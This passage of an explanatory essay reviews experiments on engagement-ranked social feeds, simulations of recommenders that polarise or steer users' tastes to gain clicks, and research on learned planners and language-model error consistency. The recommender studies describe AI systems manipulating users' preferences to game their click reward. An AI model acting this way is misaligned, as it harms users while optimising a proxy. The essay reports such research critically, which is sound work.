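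Their model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the present post, and a considered self, which thinks about the whole visit. It treats the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones. A post is worth v on average to the considered self, and the time it takes would be worth W if spent elsewhere. After each post, the considered self wants to go on with probability q. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it, but the user stays for as long as each post hooks the impulsive self, which happens with probability p. A user who visits at all will view, on average,

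1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

posts, and the visit will have an average net value of

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The second term in each formula comes from the part of the visit when the user would rather have left. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9.

| Chance that a post hooks the impulsive self (p) | Posts viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
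| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the user sees that visits have become a waste of time and quits. Until then, a company that measured only visit length would have thought the feed was improving. If it had made the posts interesting for longer, by raising q to 0.95 and leaving p at 0, users would have viewed 20 posts and gained 20. These visits would look almost the same in the company's data as the 19-post visits, but they would be worth twenty times as much to the user.

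Posts that hook people can also be better posts. If v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, the net value climbs from 10 to about 14.7 at p = 0.68, then falls to zero at about p = 0.95, while engagement rises throughout. This would be an extremal Goodhart failure, because the proxy works well until the company optimises it too far.

The company in this model wants to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. But the model can't show whether any real feed has passed the peak.

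### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared revealed and stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users. Each user's browser collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Each user rated both sets, mixed in random order. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan.

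The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations moves an average tweet above about 68 per cent of the others, and a difference of 0.06 above about 52 per cent. The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents, and they lowered readers' opinion of those opponents by 0.17.

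Twitter's own A/B tests found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. Overall, people also said they slightly preferred the ranked tweets, which made them a little happier as well as angrier. The evidence of a Goodhart failure is therefore limited to political tweets, where ranking by engagement chose ones that people wanted less than those they would have seen without ranking.

Random error in Twitter's predictions can't easily explain this, because random error alone (a purely regressional failure) would leave the selected tweets no worse than unselected ones. The error probably depends on the goal, because anger provokes replies and also puts people off. The ranked feed may also have done worse because it could include political tweets from accounts users didn't follow.

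Milli and colleagues then used each person's answers to build a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets, starting with the ones that person had said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. What people say they want is therefore also a proxy, at least if the goal is to help political opponents understand each other. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by putting the less hostile ones first, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

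The audit covered a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. They also had to judge every tweet, including ones they might have scrolled past. These are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers, but they don't obviously explain why the same people wanted ranked tweets more in general but less in politics.

### Switching ranking off

The largest trials took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, when university researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

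Participants who kept Facebook's ranking spent 73 per cent more time there each day than the average US user, and those with a chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). Removing the ranking therefore cut time on Facebook by 21 per cent. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, such a fall could mean that people lost posts they valued or that they escaped posts they would have regretted, and we can't tell which from time alone. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that some of the time went to TikTok and YouTube, so not everyone used it to get away from ranked feeds.

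On Facebook's chronological feed, uncivil posts fell by 43 per cent, but posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69 per cent, from 2.6 to about 4.4 per cent of the feed. Facebook's ranking was apparently filtering out some of the untrustworthy posts. It may normally filter out fewer, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed around the election, and these reduced misinformation for the users who kept that feed.

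Changing the feed had no significant effect on **affective polarisation** (hostility towards supporters of the other party) or on any of the study's main political attitudes. Two related Facebook experiments, one that removed reshared posts and one that showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, also found no significant effect on polarisation.

The trials are strong evidence against large changes in attitude within three months, but weak evidence against small ones. Eckles (2023), a former Facebook employee, reports in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* having guessed, before seeing the results, that every effect on survey answers would be 0.02 standard deviations or smaller. The standard errors were at least 0.01, so the experiment would have missed a real effect of 0.02 about half the time. Eckles also notes that news knowledge fell slightly,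 by 0.035 standard deviations, among people with the chronological feed.

### Switching ranking on

Most people in the Facebook trial had already been reading ranked feeds for years. If ranking changes people early and the change lasts, switching it off will seem to have no effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test this because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

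The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk for those that are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
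| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The ranked feed contained about 20 per cent more conservative posts than the chronological one and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who turn the ranking off still follow the accounts it led them to, which could explain why the Facebook trial found so little.

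This explanation is plausible but uncertain. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the survey didn't measure, and they were a fairly small group. Most participants' compliance was also self-reported, and 85 per cent said they had mostly or always used their assigned feed. The change in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly affected. A platform with different content or a different owner might have a different effect.

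Even the effect on engagement may depend on timing. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed, treating people as followers of any account they had retweeted the month before. The simulated switch increased engagement in about a third of months.

The shift towards conservative opinions shows that a ranker can have a side effect that appears nowhere in its objective, and that the effect can outlast the ranking. The shift isn't in itself a Goodhart failure, because engagement went up, as the company presumably wanted, and users reported no change in well-being. Whether the shift was a loss depends on one's politics.

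### Changing what the ranking favours

Other researchers have kept the ranked feed and changed the posts it favours. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this without X's help, using a browser extension that reordered the feed before it reached the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of contempt for democracy or for the other party, such as support for political violence, and marked posts with at least four. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 US users took part for ten days. They saw their ordinary feeds for three days, then for a week some saw far fewer of the marked posts and others saw more.

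The participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer marked posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1. In short surveys placed inside the feed, seeing fewer marked posts reduced anger by 5 points out of 100, but the effect on emotions had disappeared by the time of the post-experiment survey.

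Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but the trial was too small to rule one out. People who saw fewer marked posts liked 4.15 per cent of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group. If that fall of about a sixth is real, it would worry any company that ranks by likes.

The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts make people more hostile. It is weaker evidence against engagement ranking, because the marked posts didn't get more engagement than other political posts. Political posts did get more engagement than non-political ones, so ranking by engagement might still favour hostile posts by favouring political ones.

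*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer and larger trial. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension gave 9,386 people either their usual Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or feeds altered by one of five new rankers. One ranker moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up, and another also moved insults and outrage down. A third added political posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties, a fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both sides, and a fifth added reliable news.

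On average, the five new rankers reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. The researchers had preregistered ten main outcomes, so at least one "significant" result was fairly likely even if none of them had really changed. But all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and the result agrees with Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, so the effect is probably real, though tiny.

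The new rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, but they made people's reported experiences slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. A company that replaced engagement with a measure of polarisation would therefore have a new proxy that left out something users care about, which is the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

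People with the new rankers spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Outsiders were able to increase the time people spent on X by reordering posts according to how constructive they were, so X's own ranking was not the best possible for holding attention. One reason may be that X maximises a weighted sum of predicted reactions, in which viewing time counts for little.

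These times come only from desktop computers, since the extension didn't work on phones, where most people use social media. Fewer than 4,000 people answered the final survey, although those who dropped out didn't differ significantly from the rest.

### Fewer advertisements, fewer notifications

Companies can run longer and larger experiments than academics, and some have found that short tests can be misleading even by the company's own standards. Suppose a search page carries two advertisements and each gets a click on 3 per cent of pages, making 6 clicks per 100 pages. With four advertisements, each might get a click on 2.5 per cent of pages, making 10. Four would look better in a two-week test. But people may gradually learn to ignore advertisements, and if the rate for each falls to 1.4 per cent, the total drops to 5.6 and the company is worse off than with two.

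Google found that this kind of learning happens. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the company measured it. For about three months, Google showed some randomly chosen browsers more or fewer advertisements than usual. It then showed all the browsers the same advertisements, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned. To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers also gave the changed number of advertisements to a fresh random sample of browsers each day and compared that sample with browsers that had been getting the changed number for weeks.

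People's willingness to click approached its new level along a roughly exponential curve. If half of such a change happens in the first month, a two-week test captures only about 29 per cent of the full change. In Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), *Focus on the Long-Term*, people learned to ignore advertisements after seeing irrelevant ones or clicking through to bad pages, and became more willing to click after good ones.

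Google then cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but give no revenue figures. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the failure was causal, because showing more advertisements changed how people responded to them. The finding may not carry over to every site, since in a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, hiding 82 per cent of the advertisements increased time on the site by only 6 per cent.

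Meta had a similar experience with notifications. The blog post *Notifications* (2023) quotes the company's data scientists on a Facebook test that sent some users only a few notifications. Usage fell at first, but the team kept the test running for a year because it suspected that happier users would eventually come back more often. By the end, people who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more. If the team had stopped early, it would have concluded that more notifications were better.

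Instagram, which Meta also owns, fixed a different causal failure. Its earlier model predicted whether somebody would click on a notification, but clicks often accompany visits without causing them. Suppose one user clicks half the time but would have opened the app anyway, while another clicks a tenth of the time and would otherwise have stayed away. A ranker that predicts clicks will send the notification to the first user, who would have visited without it. Meta (2022) replaced this model with one that estimates how much difference a notification makes. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement.

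These examples are encouraging, because each company noticed the problem and changed its proxy. But longer tests help users only when their interests coincide with the company's. If people come to regret the hours they spend on an app but keep returning anyway, their use will look like a success in a year-long test of usage. Companies also have little reason to publish experiments in which they lost money by treating users better, so the published ones probably make the interests of users and companies look closer than they are.

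### Changes that affect everyone

All these academic trials changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users. Everyone else, including the people who wrote the posts, kept the usual ranking. If writers have learned that anger attracts an audience, their angry posts will appear in chronological feeds too. Comparing the two feeds then misses part of the ranking's effect, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge.

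Stray and colleagues expect that their rankers would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. That could happen, but people might also learn to imitate compassion to rank higher, just as people on X learned to solicit replies. A trial that writers don't know about can't detect this kind of adversarial failure.

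The evidence is therefore strongest on what ranking shows users, where the differences are often large. Effects on political attitudes are small and inconsistent, and the trials that measured well-being found no effect on it. The length of the trials may explain some of this pattern. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, so some participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment could have been reading one for seven years before spending seven weeks without it.

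## Simulations and audits: whether recommenders change users' preferences

Stuart Russell's best-known warning about social media is that a recommender that maximises clicks will change what people like as well as learn it. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he says it will get the most clicks by sending people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", who will click more on whatever comes next. In *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, he calls this "modifying people to be more predictable".

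A recommender can get more clicks from people who are more predictable, even if they are no keener on its stories overall. Suppose a reader clicks on half the cricket stories and half the political stories. The recommender gets 50 clicks per 100 stories, whatever it shows. If the reader came to click on 90 per cent of the political stories and 10 per cent of the cricket stories, the recommender could show only politics and get 90.

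The system doesn't need a model of the human mind to do this. In a podcast for the World Economic Forum, Russell explains that it represents each person as a record of what it offered them and whether they clicked. It learns which item to send next, given that record, to get the most clicks in the long run. Russell thinks the companies didn't intend any resulting polarisation, though their profits give them a reason to leave the algorithm alone.

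### Three conditions

The claim holds only if the system looks far enough ahead for the change to increase total clicks. Suppose a reader clicks on a fifth of all posts, but would click on two fifths after seeing ten irritating posts, which get clicks only a tenth of the time. Showing the irritating posts lowers the expected number of clicks from two to one over those ten posts, but raises it from six to nine over thirty. The two strategies break even at fifteen posts, so a system that maximises clicks over fewer posts than that would lose clicks by irritating the reader.

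Recommendations must also be able to change people in this way, and the system needs data from which it can learn this. If no earlier recommender showed people ten irritating posts in a row, the records contain no examples of what happens next. Even if the records do contain examples, the later gain in clicks has to be distinguishable from ordinary week-to-week variation.

Russell told the World Economic Forum that the companies keep the relevant data to themselves and that the available analyses were suggestive but "not conclusive". He said his statement that algorithms have learned to manipulate people is based on mathematical models.

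### A program that polarises its readers

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a small world that meets all three conditions. A program recommends 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each time users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this very simplified rule on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised.

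The program used Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Its only inputs were the number of articles it had shown from each source and the number of those the user had clicked. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists couldn't be polarised in this simulation, and the program showed them articles they liked.

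Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. A feed that changes users' preferences by accident therefore doesn't count.

They also tried a simple rule that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks to the source with the best click rate. It scored about as well as the trained program. They find this worrying because the program settled on polarising people every time they retrained it, even though a safer strategy was nearly as good. But the result also suggests that tampering added little to the program's score. A learner can find a small advantage in a simulation it can repeat indefinitely, but noise in a real feed might hide that advantage.

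### Greedy and long-horizon recommenders compared

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared a greedy recommender with one that planned ahead. The simulated users' tastes varied along one dimension and started out similar. Carroll and colleagues assumed, following a theory from economics, that people gradually adopt tastes that suit what they expect to be offered. Carroll and colleagues also made users with certain tastes choose more consistently than other users, so a recommender could score higher by moving people towards those tastes.

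The table scores the items that users chose in three ways: by their tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

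Planning ahead raised engagement by 31 per cent, but the items users chose had no value to them by the standard of their original tastes. The greedy recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far.

The last column is there because some changes in taste are welcome. Russell told the World Economic Forum that reading the Financial Times also changes a person's preferences, and that nobody wants to keep the preferences of a newborn baby. He adds that people turned into extremists by a feed would think their new opinions were correct. Asking users whether they are satisfied therefore can't reveal this kind of harm. Random recommendations give a rough idea of how people would have changed without being steered.

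The penalty worked, but it cut engagement by 30 per cent compared with the unpenalised long-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company would probably disagree, given that YouTube's researchers thought a gain of just under 1 per cent in viewing time was worth reporting.

Carroll and colleagues also tested whether a recommender could learn all this from ordinary records. They fitted a user model to 7,500 recorded sequences of ten choices each, then trained a long-horizon recommender on that model alone. The recommender still moved the simulated users far from their original tastes. This makes the data condition look easier to meet, at least in a simulation where taste has one dimension and the researchers already know the formula by which people choose. They acknowledge that they picked a set-up in which manipulation would be rewarded, and that nobody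 had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

Real people may also resist being steered. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who notice their opinions drifting and deliberately ignore some recommendations. These users consume less as a result, so steering people too hard could hurt the platform.

### Drift without a planner

A greedy ranker would never show the ten irritating posts, because it counts only the next click, but it can still change people's preferences. Suppose a reader likes politics slightly more than cricket. The ranker shows politics, and reading about politics makes the reader more interested in it. The gap between the two interests widens every day, although the ranker is only responding to the reader's current tastes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that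 having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. This drift starts from what people already click on, whereas a ranker that plans ahead can give up clicks now to shift their interests towards something else.

Krueger and colleagues' main finding is that greedy learners can end up behaving like planners if something selects among them. They tested this with a game in which a learner either cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting gains it half a point immediately but loses it a whole point in the next round, so always defecting earns −0.5 per round, while always cooperating earns 0. A greedy learner should still defect, because it ignores the next round, and ordinary greedy learners almost always did.

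The researchers then trained many greedy learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these populations learned to cooperate. A learner that happened to cooperate benefited from its own earlier cooperation, so it scored well and the selection step copied it. Cooperation emerged more often in larger populations and with more frequent selection.

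Staff who run A/B tests do something similar. Suppose they compare two greedy rankers, and one happens to show people the ten irritating posts first. After thirty posts it has nine clicks per reader and the other has six, so the staff adopt it, though neither they nor the ranker planned to change anyone. This seems a more likely route to Russell's outcome than a ranker that plans months ahead, because companies already run tests that last for weeks or longer. However, the change in people has to be large enough to show up in the test, and staff may drop a version that irritates people before it gains the extra clicks.

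Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing readers an article always made them more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. Selecting among 20 click-predicting networks made predictions improve faster, but it also made readers' interests shift sooner and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Selection increased the drift among networks that predicted more than about 60 per cent of clicks correctly, but reduced it among weaker ones. This fits Russell's slogan that better AI makes the outcome worse. Because the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the result shows only that selection can amplify it.

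They tried to remove the incentive by constantly moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit another. This worked well in the game but not on the news site. The equivalent in A/B testing would be to give each user a different version every day. A serious drawback is that Facebook could then never have discovered that people who get fewer notifications eventually visit more.

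Even without selection, a greedy Q-learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last action, so it credited cooperation with rewards that came from having cooperated the round before. A designer therefore can't be sure that a system will act greedily just because its objective counts only the next click.

### Bots that copy real viewers

Auditors of real recommenders have to separate the system's effect from what people would have chosen without it. Counting clicks can't do this, as Instagram found with its notifications. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer shopping for gloves who clicks on a recommended hat but might have searched for one anyway.

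Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) did this for political videos in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They picked 125 viewing histories, including many with a lot of far-right videos, from the browsing records of 87,988 people in the US. For each history, four bots with their own accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched, while the others followed fixed rules, such as always playing the first video in the sidebar.

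Suppose the real person's later videos have an average partisan score of 0.20 and the rule-following bot's have 0.12. The person chose videos that were more partisan on average than those YouTube would have supplied, and the difference of 0.08 measures the person's own contribution. Measuring this takes both scores, because someone who looked only at the person couldn't tell whether the person or YouTube was responsible, while the bot alone would show only that YouTube recommends partisan videos.

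Bots that relied on recommendations saw videos that were less partisan, on average, than those watched by the people whose viewing they had copied. The gap was small for centrists and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, and following recommendations for longer didn't make the videos more extreme. In another experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to moderate ones. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 or 40 moderate videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

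This is good evidence that YouTube wasn't leading people to extreme videos in early 2023, at least on desktop computers. It may have been doing so before YouTube made changes in 2019 that it said cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

A more basic limitation of the method, as a test of Russell's claim, is that a bot has no preferences to change. If years of YouTube recommendations had given somebody a taste for far-right videos, Hosseinmardi and colleagues would count that taste as the person's own. Their audit tests whether the recommender supplies more extreme videos than people choose, but it provides little evidence about how people came to have those preferences.

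Other audits with simulated users have the same gap, because they measure changes in the feed, which can happen without any change in the person. *The cultural ecology of social media* reports that in a study with 100,000 fake YouTube accounts, recommendations moved closer to each account's apparent politics but rarely led to problematic channels. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) separates drift towards whatever a user seems to prefer from drift towards divisive topics in particular.

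### Experiments with people

Researchers need to study real people to find out whether recommendations change them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes four experiments with almost 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on participants' attitudes in the short term, though the experiments couldn't rule out slower effects or effects on a few vulnerable people. On X, by contrast, seven weeks of the ranked feed changed some political opinions, so recommendations can probably change people at least a little.

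*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Users changed what they engaged with, and the recommender learned from this behaviour and rearranged their feeds. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. A short campaign can therefore have lasting effects through a deployed recommender. But people designed this campaign, and it may have revealed interests that users already had instead of creating new ones.

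The simulations show that a recommender can learn to improve its results by changing users' preferences when all three conditions hold. None of these audits or experiments found a real recommender giving up clicks now to make its users easier to please later. They weren't designed to look for this, so their failure to find it is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The long-horizon systems that companies have described look ahead by hours or to the next visit, which leaves little time to benefit from a slow change in someone's tastes. Russell's claim is therefore plausible as a warning about more capable systems, but he had too little evidence to say that existing algorithms had already learned to do this.

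A company could test the claim with the method Google used for advertisements. It would give some users a long-horizon ranker and others a greedy one for a year, then show both groups the same feed. If the long-horizon ranker had made its users more predictable, the company could then forecast their clicks more accurately than the other group's. The records from the first few months would also show whether that ranker had passed up easy clicks, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's program did when it sent right-wing articles to left-wing readers.

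## Experiments on general systems: learned planners and language models

AI researchers have built systems that lack some of the five marks of a narrow maximiser. The supplied model seems the easiest of the five to do without. X's ranker already works without a supplied model, but it never plans several steps ahead.

### Games without a rulebook

Planning greatly improves play in a game with exact rules. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched ahead and 3,055 when it played its neural network's first choice without searching. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

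AlphaGo Zero searched using rules its programmers wrote. In 2019 Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced MuZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it. One part of MuZero turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. Another predicts the reward and the next list after any move, and a third estimates how promising each position and move is. Before each move in Go, MuZero runs 800 simulations inside this model. The model can leave out scenery that has no effect on the score, because its training doesn't require it to reproduce the screen.

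MuZero played Go, chess and shogi at least as well as DeepMind's best program that was given the rules, and it set a record across 57 Atari video games. DeepMind later adapted it to compress YouTube videos, and in 2022 reported that it reduced the data by an average of 4 per cent. Doing without a supplied model therefore reduced performance very little in these domains. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and people still supplied the possible moves and the score.

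DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, also learns a model but does its planning during training. It simulates sequences of about 15 steps inside the model and adjusts a second network, the policy, towards actions that earn more reward. The trained policy then picks each action without looking ahead. It therefore isn't an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, although optimisation produced its behaviour.

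Hafner's team ran Dreamer with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, training it anew for each task. In Minecraft, it became the first program to find diamonds from scratch without human examples. A player has to cut wood, make tools, and mine and smelt iron before digging for a diamond. Random play would practically never get that far, so the program earned a point for each of twelve items along the way. Dreamer also discounted future rewards, so a reward 1,000 steps away counted for about 5 per cent as much as an immediate one. People still supplied the objective and limited the horizon, even in a very open-ended game.

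### Robots that plan with learned models

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design for general intelligence that is close to a blueprint for a general maximiser. It would work much like a refinery's MPC program. A learned model of the world would predict the results of possible actions, and a search would look for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. *VJEPA* (2026) explains that LeCun wanted predictions on several levels and timescales. A high level might plan a journey while a low level planned the steps to the front door. Designers would fix part of the cost function and the machine would learn the rest.

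Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) tested part of the idea. It has 1.2 billion parameters and learned from over a million hours of internet video, but only 62 hours of robot recordings, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). One network, E, turns a picture into a list of numbers. Another, P, predicts what the list will be after an arm movement a. The robot looks for the movement that minimises

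‖P(E(now), a) − E(goal)‖,

which is the distance between the predicted list and the list for a photograph of the goal. It makes the movement, takes a new picture and plans again. Meta reported that robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories picked up new objects and put them in the right place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts.

The system took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a rival system that predicted whole images took about 4 minutes. For longer tasks, people also had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages, such as the hand holding the cup. These photographs served a similar purpose to the points given in Minecraft for steps toward the diamond.

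Later work aims to loosen these limits. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps a similar planner but trains the predictor on a large mixture of robot demonstrations. *FF-JEPA* (2026) aims to learn the intermediate goals for longer plans. These are advances, but the planners still choose only among robot movements.

Robots can also act without this kind of search, because a robot policy can turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its policy π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, which is a much broader job than moving cups around a table.

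### What a language model computes

Language models share fewer of the distinguishing features of industrial optimisers than learned planners do. They can output any text, and with tools they can also run programs, edit files and search the web. They can represent themselves and their operators because they learn from text, and people write a great deal about AI systems and the companies that make them.

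Training starts with a huge collection of text, divided into short pieces called tokens. It adjusts the network's parameters to minimise

−Σ log p(next token | the text before it),

which penalises the network for giving a low probability to the token that really came next. Reinforcement learning then makes answers more likely if people or automatic tests score them highly. After training, the network gives each possible next token a probability, and the program usually draws one at random. It repeats this until the answer is complete, without calculating a score for the answer as a whole. In Millidge's terms, the optimising is amortised.

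People can add a search to a language model by generating many answers and keeping the one that passes the most tests. A model can also do a kind of search in its reasoning by writing down several plans and comparing them, but it may compare the next set by a different standard.

This design has produced far broader abilities than any of the planners. By late 2026 leading agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They must be fairly steady to do this. If a task had 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruined it, an agent would need a 99.93 per cent chance of getting each step right to succeed half the time. Agents probably make mistakes more often than that but fix many of them, for example by running tests on their code. The same kind of feedback kept the tank controller working when its model was wrong.

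### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A maximiser with the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models fail this way by giving each model the same question at least 30 times in most experiments. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 50 minutes. A model that answers 54, 55, 55 and 56 has a bias of 5 and a variance of 0.5, so its total error, the squared bias plus the variance, is 25.5. A model that answers 40, 45, 55 and 60 is right on average, so its total error of 62.5 is all variance. **Error-incoherence** is the share of the total error that comes from variance, which is about 2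 per cent for the first model and 100 per cent for the second.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

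Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues checked this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, made most of them slightly more consistent. Long reasoning therefore may not cause the inconsistency, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong.

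Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes than smaller ones. On easy questions, their remaining mistakes were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, their mistakes tended to be less consistent, although this trend was noisy. Averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to about a tenth, but an agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as permanently deleting somebody's file.

### Teaching a network to imitate an optimiser

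Another of their experiments comes closest to industrial optimisation. It used the function

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

which has the shape of a stretched bowl with its lowest point at b. This is a convex problem, the easy kind. Hägele and colleagues wrote a simple optimiser that walks downhill, and recorded many of its walks. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position, with both written out as digits.

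In the test, each network took its own steps, starting each one where the previous step ended. As the networks got larger, they got closer to the minimum, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

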